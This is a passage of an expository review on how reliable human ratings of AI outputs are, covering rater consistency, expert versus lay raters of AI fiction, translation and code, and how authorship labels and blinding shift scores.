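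They found no explanation for 121 pairs in the first set (32%) and 90 in the second (23%). In one case, a developer called a piece of code neutral and a very similar piece readable.

Vitale and colleagues conclude that up to a third of the evaluations are inconsistent, but their figures count pairs of scores, and one careless score can make every pair it appears in inconsistent. If one score in six were careless, about 31% of random pairs would contain at least one careless score. The method also relies on the researchers' judgement. They may have missed reasons that made sense to the person reading the code, or found reasons for scores that were in fact careless. In the second set, the two researchers at first disagreed on 15% of pairs.

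Qiu and colleagues directly tested whether raters of AI outputs agree with themselves by showing them some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Of 24 repeated judgements for each question, the raters gave the same score in 16 for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point. Scores from different raters, however, were more than one point apart in 22% of comparisons for overall similarity and 19% for meaning.

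With only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as 12%. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement over meaning arose because raters had different but fairly stable ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning. Raters are plausibly also stable on simpler judgements. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person labelled news stories by topic twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80.

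None of the HealthBench physicians judged the same case twice, so nobody knows whether they are this stable. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore can't tell how much of the 81.8% comes from physicians' judgments varying from one occasion to the next. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies and, on borderline cases, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

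### Is "substantial" agreement enough?

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words, but their scales differ. On the scale in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, an alpha from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses a stricter scale, where 0.80 or more is "reliable", 0.67 to 0.79 is "tentative" and anything lower is "unreliable". The alpha of 0.62 for the fluency of Java summaries is therefore "substantial" on the first scale but "unreliable" on the second. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites another convention, in which a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.60 indicates strong agreement.

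None of these cut-offs follows from the mathematics. The statisticians Landis and Koch, who proposed the best-known labels in 1977, called their divisions arbitrary. The cut-offs also stay the same regardless of how varied the outputs were and whether the coefficient describes one rater or an average of nine.

How reliable ratings need to be depends on their use. Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. A single score is typically off by about 0.7 points if reliability is 0.5, and by about 0.45 points if it is 0.8. At either level, a single score would be a poor basis for rejecting a program that scored 3 when the pass mark is 3.5. But a reliability of 0.5 could be enough for comparing two AI systems over several hundred outputs each, because the random errors would mostly average out.

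Raters can agree very closely and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three people and five AI models labelled the same messages. The overlap between two labellers was the number of labels both chose divided by the number at least one chose. It averaged about 0.52 between people and ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between models, but was only 0.23 to 0.34 between people and models. Agreement within each group alone would make the models seem about as reliable as the people, although the two groups read the messages differently.

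### When disagreement is not an error

Coefficients of agreement treat every difference between raters as a defect. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because people can have good reasons to differ. Vitale and colleagues show a few lines of Java that some developers scored 5 for readability and others 1, so an average of 3 would reflect neither group's opinion. They suggest the first group liked how short the code was, while the second disliked its missing indentation and vague names.

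Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the task. A separate group of physicians had sorted many of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. The physicians judging the answers disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Disagreement between two physicians is therefore some evidence that the question needs rewriting, but it is weak evidence in any one case because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

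Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the physicians' verdicts instead of reducing them to one correct answer, so that evaluators can distinguish a model that sides with a minority of physicians from one that is simply wrong.

Having raters score the same outputs again helps to separate passing noise from lasting differences, but a lasting difference isn't always a matter of taste. A rater who never checks facts will keep disagreeing about accuracy with one who does, because the first rater repeats the same mistakes. On readability, both raters may be right, and a buyer choosing a tool for a whole team would want to know if half the team gave it a 5 and the other half a 1.

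## How do a rater's knowledge and experience change the scores?

The student who scored the hundred programs for Miah and Zhu was a beginner with ChatGPT. A professional R programmer might have scored them differently, and which scores to believe would depend on why the two raters disagreed.

### Four reasons why an expert's score might differ

Suppose an AI system writes a function that averages salaries by department. The function is one dense line of code, and it skips employees with missing salaries without warning. A beginner gives it 5 out of 5, and an experienced programmer gives it 2.

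The programmer may have noticed the skipped employees when the beginner didn't. Or the two may have used different criteria, because the beginner wants an answer today and the programmer is thinking of whoever has to change the code next year. The programmer may also be a severe rater who would have taken three points off any program. Or their tastes may differ, since two people who agree that code should be readable can still disagree about whether the same line is elegant or ugly.

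If the programmer noticed a real fault, the beginner's score is wrong as a rating of accuracy, but if the two used different criteria, both scores could be right. The four explanations leave different traces in the data:

| Explanation | Pattern in the scores | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Experts score lower mainly where a fault is hard to see | Point out the fault to everyone and have them score again |
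| Criteria | The groups differ most on outputs that are good in one way and bad in another | Have everyone score each quality separately, using the same definitions |
| Severity | Experts score every output lower by about the same amount | Have everyone choose between pairs of outputs, which cancels severity |
| Taste | The groups still differ when they share definitions and know about every fault | Have the same people score again later, to rule out noise |

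The line between criteria and taste is blurry, since a strong taste can usually be written up as a criterion.

### Trained readers and general readers of fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The 28 human writers had graduate training in creative writing, nearly all from master of fine arts (MFA) programmes at leading American universities. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed.

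Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as the trained readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online recruitment site. Together the two groups made 10,920 choices.

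At first, the models worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. Trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (odds ratio 0.13 for quality), but general readers leaned towards the AI writing (odds ratio 1.82).

The odds ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, so a value below 1 means readers preferred the human passage. It makes preferences look larger than they are, because every win for one passage is also a loss for the other. If trained readers pick the AI passage 26.5% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.36 and the human passage's odds are 2.77, which gives a ratio of 0.13. These readers chose the human writing a little less than three times out of four, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their preferences as six- to eight-fold.

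The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the 50 authors. Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference.

| AI text and question | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Share choosing AI | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
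| Prompted, style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

(The percentages for prompted text follow from the odds ratios. The ones for fine-tuned text are the paper's own estimates.)

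Severity can't explain the difference between the groups, because a harsh reader is harsh on both passages.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa of 0.08 means that two of them picked the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with about 51% by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because general readers have diverse tastes. Some may also have skimmed, or seen little difference between the passages. Whatever the reason, the 57% is a slight overall preference in a group whose individual choices varied widely.

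The trained readers agreed much more, and their agreement on quality rose after fine-tuning even though their choices were then split more evenly between human and AI passages. A kappa of 0.67 means two of them picked the same passage about 84% of the time. They largely agreed on which AI passages were better than the human ones.

Results from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, partly explain why the trained readers changed their minds. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those with higher Pangram scores, while general readers didn't mark them down. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram scores and trained readers' choices, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Trained readers were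 probably reacting in part to clichés, though some may have recognised AI writing and marked it down for that reason. General readers' choices alone don't show whether they missed the clichés or didn't mind them.

### What the readers' reasons add

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave for their choices, comparing 28 experts with 131 lay readers. The experts are apparently the same people as in the 2025 study, since the agreement figures match, so this is a closer look at their judgements rather than an independent replication.

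Chakrabarty and Dhillon settled each comparison by majority vote, among three experts or among five lay readers. With prompted AI text, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of comparisons and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. With fine-tuned text, the figures fell to 37.8% and 31.1%, and the gap to 6.7 points. For style, the gap went from 19.3 points to −1.1. (A majority vote makes a lean look stronger, which helps explain why the experts' 82.7% is higher than the 73.5% of their individual choices.)

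Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but they had only 90 comparisons. The 2025 analysis used individual choices and a larger group of general readers, and it still found a clear difference. Trained readers chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time, compared with 70% for general readers. The gap was much smaller than before fine-tuning, mostly because the experts' choices changed. The size of an expert–lay gap therefore depends on the outputs as well as the readers, so a gap measured on one model's writing may not hold for the next model's.

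When giving their reasons, lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote more, an average of 126 words compared with 79 for lay readers, and discussed the narrator's voice, imagery and sentence structure.

In one comparison, an expert liked a passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", but a lay reader marked it down because its conversational style was hard to follow. Both had noticed the voice, so they must have differed in criteria or taste. Another lay reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. In a third comparison, of passages in the style of Marilynne Robinson, the expert and the lay reader chose the same one. The expert explained how its repeated clauses built a rhythm, while the lay reader called it "very poetic".

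This is decent evidence that criteria differ, but writing programmes also teach people to explain their reactions to a text. A lay reader may be put off by the same cliché as an expert but only be able to say that the passage doesn't flow.

The experts' criteria weren't fixed either. When the researchers told the writers weeks later which passages came from AI, one writer admitted to judging mainly by readability and worried about having picked "the easier" passage over the more distinctive one.

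### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation is a better place to look for errors that only experts notice, because a fluent translation can contain mistakes that nobody can detect without understanding the original.

By 2017 there was evidence that crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, rated machine translation too generously. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and made very few corrections when they had the chance.

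A year later, other researchers announced that a machine had matched professional translators on Chinese news, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Läubli and colleagues tested the claim again with two professional translators and three native Chinese-speaking researchers in language technology. Each person ranked a human translation and two machine translations of the same sentences. In scores calculated from the rankings, the human translation was well ahead of the better machine translation among the professionals (2.25 to 1.20). Among the researchers, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, close enough that the difference could be chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, though the absolute difference was small (kappa was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the researchers). With only five raters, one unusual person could account for much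 of the difference between the groups.

Professionals also needed enough text to use their knowledge. In another experiment, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which translation conveyed the original meaning better. When the translators saw single sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%. The machine had translated the name of one event as the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, a sentence later, as the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". Even a rater with excellent Chinese can't catch that inconsistency when seeing one sentence at a time.

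In a much larger comparison, reported in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The translations came from the 2020 contest run by WMT, the annual conference on machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a system called THUNLP first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top and THUNLP seventh. The crowd workers' average scores for all ten were within 0.28 points of each other, so their ranking may have been mostly noise.

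The English-to-German scores are more revealing. Averaging the published scores for three human translations and seven machines gives this:

| | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 5.18 | 4.79 | 0.39 |
| Machine translations | 5.00 | 3.68 | 1.32 |

The professionals took more than three times as much off the machine translations as off the human ones, as we would expect if they noticed errors that the crowd workers missed. If they had merely been more severe, they would have taken about the same amount off both.

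Inattention could produce a similar pattern, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 5 will also score human and machine translations alike. Each professional scored about 7,000 short passages and each crowd worker about 50 on average, so the groups differed in how much practice they had, and probably in commitment, as well as in knowledge of translation.

Crowd workers and professionals may also use different criteria. One of the German translations was a free one that linguists had made by rewording an existing human translation as much as possible. Crowd workers ranked it behind two machine translation systems, but professionals ranked it above all seven. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check against the original.

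The professionals also differed from one another in how severely they scored and what they counted as an error. In a separate part of the study, six of them marked individual errors in the German translations under the same instructions. The most severe gave about 45% more penalty points than the most lenient. One often marked phrases as awkward in style, and another hardly ever did.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* that the contest's organisers stopped using crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and moved to professional annotators for every language pair. For Chinese to English, the professional human translation scored worse than most of the machine translations. This is evidence against the objection that translators might simply prefer the work of other translators, which would undermine Freitag and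 colleagues' use of professional judgement as the standard.

The 2023 organisers also found that a simple scale and detailed error marking produced comparable rankings. Freitag and colleagues had found similar rankings when professionals used both methods, though the scores for single passages matched only moderately. The choice of raters therefore seems to have affected system rankings more than the choice of format did. The conference still used professional annotators in 2025.

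Crowd workers have sometimes been good enough. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which the pooled judgements of bilingual crowd workers were very similar to those of people who built translation systems. Machine translations were much worse then, and people who aren't translators can recognize a garbled sentence. As errors get subtler, fewer people can see them, so raters who were adequate for one generation of AI systems may be inadequate for the next.

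### Experts miss things and disagree too

Professionals overlook errors as well. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had professionals review translations in which they or someone else had already marked the errors. The second pass improved the marking, mostly because the reviewers found errors missed in the first. An expert who reads a text once and reports no errors has therefore probably missed some.

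Knowledge also doesn't help with errors that raters don't look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts tested an AI system that answers questions about research papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers. One noticed an answer implying that two states could occur together, which anyone in the field would know is impossible. But only one expert in ten deliberately checked whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong ones by accident. A colleague without their training might have caught more of these errors by checking every reference.

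Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. They judged how far the replies soothed the person, endorsed their view or helped them see the situation differently. Their weighted kappas ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Lay raters agreed less, with intraclass correlations of 0.08 to 0.27, a measure that usually comes out close to that form of kappa. The comparison is rough because the two groups rated different sets of replies.

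Experts' ratings were far less reliable in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where they rated simulated counselling sessions in which an AI played both counsellor and client. The reliability of a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales. On the fifth it was 0.03, perhaps because the simulated clients were so compliant that the counsellor had little chance to show the skill being rated. A single score for one of these sessions would therefore have been nearly useless, even from a well-qualified expert, but averaging the scores of each session's eight to ten raters raised the estimated reliability on the first four scales to about 0.8.

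### Does programming experience change ratings of code?

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, who describe a program to an AI tool in ordinary language and judge the result mainly by running it. A third had no programming background, a third were novices and a third were professional developers.

The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, with no significant difference on any of the six questions about quality. In each group, the typical respondent agreed that it can be clean and well structured, and also that it is fast to produce but often flawed. The groups differed more in their habits. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on a bug because they couldn't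 understand the code.

These similar opinions don't show that beginners and professionals would give the same program the same score. Each person judged AI-written code in general, based on their own projects, and 69% of the professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of the non-developers. One person might think well of AI-written code after reviewing it for a payment system, and another because a hobby game ran. Fawzy and colleagues also suggest that people may be repeating what they have heard about the weaknesses of AI-written code. All the survey answers, including those about checking code, are self-reported.

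The survey also shows that it is hard to classify people by experience. Of the 96 respondents whom the researchers could match to a screening question from four weeks earlier, 26% had changed their answer about which group they belonged to. Such mistakes make any real difference between groups harder to see. When Fawzy and colleagues analysed checking in more detail, the hours people spent coding without AI predicted how often they checked, but the group label no longer did. Anyone studying raters' experience would do better to ask about hours, or give a short skills test, than to rely on job titles.

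Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers a coding puzzle to attempt alone and then showed them a correct solution written by ChatGPT, with or without explanatory comments in the code. The programmers could use as much of it as they liked. Comments led them to use more of the AI's code whatever their expertise, although the researchers had expected comments to matter less to people with more expertise, who can follow code without them.

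Using code differs from rating it, and comments can be a good reason to trust a program. Half of the participants had no more than three years of programming experience, so the sample may have contained too few experts to show a difference. Still, the result fits an earlier study by Börstler and Paech, in which comments made code seem more readable regardless of how good the comments were. If a surface feature sways both beginners and experts, replacing beginners with experts won't remove the bias.

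In a more direct test, developers of different skill levels would score the same AI-written programs, some with faults planted by the researchers. Fawzy and colleagues write that nobody had directly measured how the gap between people's confidence in AI-written code and its actual quality changes with experience. Miah and Zhu assume that clear definitions keep the influence of the rater's knowledge small, but without such data this remains untested for code.

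### Whose judgement counts?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude from the experts' higher agreement that recruiting experts is important for complex, subjective tasks such as judging writing, but they acknowledge that expert writers aren't always representative of the people who buy books. If a publisher wants to know whether the public will enjoy a story, the public's enjoyment is the quality to measure, and an expert's rating is at best a prediction of it.

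The 28 trained readers were all between 25 and 35 and had come through similar programmes, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned to like the same things. Their high agreement therefore doesn't prove that they were right or that the general readers were wrong. The general readers agreed so little, though, that their average rating is a poor guide to what any one of them would like.

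The case for lay ratings is weaker when the audience can't see what it needs to judge. A German patient reading a machine-translated leaflet about a medicine is the best judge of whether it is clear to her, and a translator who finds it clumsy should defer to her. But she can't tell whether "twice a day" was "once a day" in the English original. She cares about that at least as much as the translator does, so when he checks the translation for such errors, he is applying her standard.

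It therefore helps to separate deciding what counts as good from checking whether the output meets that standard. The intended audience has the better claim to set the standard, but often needs help checking the output against it. An evaluator could ask patients to rate clarity and translators to rate accuracy, and keep the two sets of scores apart. Pooling scores from different kinds of rater can mislead. Pooling every reader's choices about the prompted fiction, for example, would have given a result that depended mostly on how many readers of each kind the researchers had happened to recruit.

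When experts and lay raters disagree about the same quality, researchers can tell the lay raters what the experts noticed and ask them to score again. The beginner who gave the salary function 5 out of 5 would probably lower the score after learning that the function leaves people out. Hearing an expert defend the conversational narrator probably wouldn't change the mind of the reader who disliked him, and that reader would be entitled to keep their opinion.

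## How does knowing who or what produced the output change the scores?

A reviewer who gives a piece of code 3 out of 5 might have given it 4 if a senior colleague had submitted it, or 2 if a note had said ChatGPT wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fiction contest and Freitag and colleagues' translation study can't measure this effect, because their human and AI versions were different texts. To measure it, researchers keep the output the same and change only the label that says who or what produced it. They assign the labels at random so that each label's raters are, on average, equally strict and skilled. If the average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

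### A job title and an AI label on the same code

*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four short pieces of code, three with planted bugs. Each piece came from a fictional author, either a Level 1 Engineer (a junior) or a Principal Engineer (a very senior one), and the accompanying message stated whether AI had assisted with the code. Every engineer saw all four combinations of job title and AI use, and the researchers shuffled which code went with which combination.

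The engineers scored the code for quality, readability and security, and then scored the author. Across the 1,788 reviews, the labels had these effects, in standard deviations:

| Label | Effect on scores for the code | Effect on scores for the author's competence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior instead of junior | +0.148 | +0.178 |
| AI instead of no AI | None detected | −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061) |

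The junior label lowered all three scores, including security, although the code was identical. The effect was small. If we picked one review at random from each group, the one from the senior-label group would have the higher score about 54% of the time.

In an earlier study of code reviews at Google, Murphy-Hill and other colleagues found that senior engineers had 62% lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong resistance from reviewers. Senior engineers may submit better code, but Butler and colleagues put the two results on a common scale and estimate that bias could account for about a third of the gap. They intend this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since one study measured ratings of competence and the other resistance.

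The result for the AI label is less certain than it looks, because the researchers didn't check whether each engineer had noticed the label. Some clearly had, since engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 optional written responses about code with the label and in 7 of 236 about code without it. But the label was one sentence in a message, while the author's title stayed at the top of the screen beside a name and photo. The title may have had more effect partly because it was easier to see.

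Some engineers may not even have noticed the author's title. When asked for the author's level after each review, they answered correctly only 48.1% of the time. Butler and colleagues suspect that many engineers gave the level they thought the code deserved, because their answers correlated much more strongly with their quality scores (0.41) than the real titles did (0.09).

### Marking down the person or the work

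Other researchers have found a clear penalty for using AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, had 1,026 engineers evaluate the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the average rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale (d = −0.31). The drop was 0.83 points for female engineers and 0.41 for male engineers.

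Ratings of the work itself averaged 7.02 in one group and 6.90 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers thought less of the engineer, but not clearly less of the code. The lower opinion of the engineer matters much more to a manager deciding on a promotion than to a researcher studying whether an AI label distorts ratings of code.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) also studied what people think of the person. In its 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell when the disclosure mentioned only proofreading. Lower trust in the person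 does not necessarily mean lower ratings of the output.

Butler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that comes closer to measuring how people rate the work. In it, Huang, Leach and colleagues found that software engineers rejected bug fixes more often when the label credited a machine instead of a person. The experiment predated the current generation of AI, and its machine label described a program working alone, whereas the Microsoft label left a human author responsible for the code.

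### Does familiarity with AI remove the penalty?

Butler and colleagues think their engineers showed no penalty because they were used to AI. Of the 447, 97.8% wrote code with it. At the company Gai and colleagues studied, only 41% of engineers had tried the in-house AI assistant after a year, and the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted it. They rated the author's competence 0.90 points lower when the author had used AI, while adopters' ratings didn't change significantly.

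This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the engineers chose whether to adopt the tool. Someone who thinks using AI is cheating will probably avoid it and think less of people who use it, and months of forced practice might not change their mind. The Microsoft experiment can't separate experience from attitude either, since only about ten of its participants never used AI to write code.

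The two studies differed in more than the reviewers' familiarity. Butler and colleagues calculate that, in their own study, a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on the rating scale, far outside the confidence interval. This comparison assumes most of Butler's engineers noticed the label. If fewer than about 46% did, those who noticed could have applied the full penalty and the average across all the engineers would still fall inside the interval.

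Other evidence suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't remove the penalty. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often, and the penalty shrank but didn't disappear among evaluators with favourable views of technology. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of American knowledge workers report using AI at work. Yet in the company's experiment with nearly 1,000 such workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the output was identical. These results again concern judgements of the person, not the output, so they don't contradict the finding that Microsoft engineers scored the code the same.

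*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) comes closer to a randomised test, and its participants did rate the output. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read a news article about a universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. Before reading, a random half of the sample had seen a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. This explanation reduced the note's effect, although the researchers had expected it to increase the effect.

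A short explanation is a weak substitute for months of use. It may also have made people suspect that AI wrote the unlabelled article, which would narrow the gap without making anyone more tolerant of AI writing. Familiarity with AI probably weakens the penalty in some settings, but none of these studies tested this by randomly assigning some raters to use AI for a long time.

### Labels on stories

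A label saying who or what wrote a text can affect judgments of literary style more than judgments of code, because a reader can't run a paragraph to see whether it works. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same styles. They then showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage in each pair better matched a given style.

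| What readers saw | Share of choices for the AI passage |
|---|---|
| No information about the author | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

The difference between correct and swapped labels is 13.7 percentage points, so the labels changed at least about one choice in seven. Overall, readers without labels slightly preferred GPT-4's passages, while those with correct labels showed no clear preference.

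Some of this effect may be a preference for famous authors, because the human label named Queneau and the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tested the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" only on AI models acting as judges. The models' bias was about as large with these labels as with the original ones, which had moved their choices by 34.3 points, but human readers might react differently.

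One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when the label credited it to Queneau. These groups are small and the drop could be chance, but Queneau's name did not appear to help a passage that visibly broke the rule. Labels may have less influence on qualities that raters can check for themselves.

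Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no clear penalty for crediting very short fiction to AI. Each reader saw one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a label crediting the story to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", some saw one crediting it to Claude, and the rest saw no label. The 254 readers in the analysis rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it, and estimated how long the author had spent on it.

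| Label | Average rating | Typical estimate of time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| No author line | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The differences in ratings could all be chance. The readers clearly took in the labels, since they thought J. Taylor had spent about 23 times as long as Claude on the same story. (Todasco and Cesare had already removed the 14.3% of recruits who couldn't correctly recall the label.)

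Todasco and Cesare's study was too small to detect a penalty of the usual size for the AI label, so it doesn't contradict *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, for which Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. In those experiments, ratings fell by 6.2% on average when readers believed that AI had written or helped to write a piece, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A drop of 6.2% from 4.72 is about 0.3 points, and Todasco and Cesare's figures are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points to a bonus of about 0.2.

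Raj and colleagues found that an AI label lowered ratings even for prize-winning stories by human authors, with no consistent sign that readers who knew AI tools better penalised AI less. Attitudes may matter more than familiarity. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude, while readers with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. The average penalty therefore depends on which readers the researchers recruit.

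### When a label makes raters more careful

A lower score under an AI label isn't always a mistake. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*](2026), readers of news articles checked the sources least with no AI disclosure, more with a one-line disclosure, and most with a detailed one. The one-line disclosure left their trust about the same, while the detailed one lowered it.

Suppose two groups rate the accuracy of the bridge summary, with its false "six months". The group that sees an AI label checks the original article, finds the error and gives the summary 2 out of 5. The other group doesn't check and gives it 4. The label caused the whole difference, but it made the rating more accurate. To tell caution from prejudice, researchers can plant errors in some outputs and leave others correct. If the label makes raters more careful, they will mark down mainly the faulty outputs, whereas prejudiced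 raters will mark down both kinds.

In Butler and colleagues' study, engineers left about as many comments on code with the AI label as on code without it, so there is no sign that the label made them read more closely.

Raters can also rely on a label instead of checking the output. If a model often invents references, raters can reasonably suspect the references in its next report. But a rater who lowers the score on that suspicion alone is rating the model's reputation, and an average of such scores will reflect that reputation rather than how good the model is.

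### Cues inside the output

Even without a label, an output's tone, length or formatting can sway raters. Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that paid raters missed more factual errors in answers that sounded confident. These cues are harder to isolate than a label, because changing them means changing the output. A model made to sound confident may also make more factual claims, and so more errors, which is why Hosking and colleagues had to check the answers for errors themselves.

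The votes from Compar:IA and *RSI Arena* can't show whether bold type and length themselves win votes, because nobody varied either one while keeping the content the same.

*Judging the Judges* compared formatted text with plain prose directly, but the comparison was too small to rule out a bias towards formatting. It found a 57% preference for formatted text, and detecting a true preference of that size would take roughly 400 independent judgements.

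A cleaner test of length would add words without adding information. A researcher could add a sentence to the bridge summary that repeats what it already says about the closure. The summary would be longer but no more accurate, so any rise in its accuracy score would be bias. This test wouldn't work for readability, because repetition can make a text harder or easier to follow.

Longer outputs could also score higher partly because they seem to have taken more effort. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who thought the author had spent longer on the story tended to enjoy it more, whatever the label (the correlation was 0.29 overall). The researchers didn't vary apparent effort separately, so readers may instead have assumed that a story they enjoyed took longer to write. But if apparent effort raises scores, a long report with many headings could score higher even when a model produced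 it in seconds.

### What blinding can and cannot remove

Blinding means hiding facts that could sway the raters, such as an author's name, title or use of AI. It is safer than asking raters to ignore those facts, because people often aren't aware of what they have noticed. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which programmers viewed proposed code changes on a website. All of them looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

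Hiding the source of an output doesn't remove cues in the output itself. A blinded rater who trusts bullet points will still give the bridge summary a 5 for accuracy. Raters may also guess the source from the style, as some of Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers may have done.

How often raters correctly guess who or what produced an output depends on the output. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people, readers of public health messages didn't suspect AI if nobody mentioned it and the text was of professional quality with no obvious flaws.

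Haverals and Martin's three conditions allow a rough check of whether blinding worked. Readers without labels preferred GPT-4's passages 55.3% of the time. This is very close to 54.7%, the average of the results for correct and swapped labels, which cancels the effect of the labels if they are equally strong in both directions. If the readers without labels had mostly recognised GPT-4's passages and held that against them, their figure should have been closer to the 47.8% for correct labels. Their instructions never mentioned AI, which probably helped the blinding.

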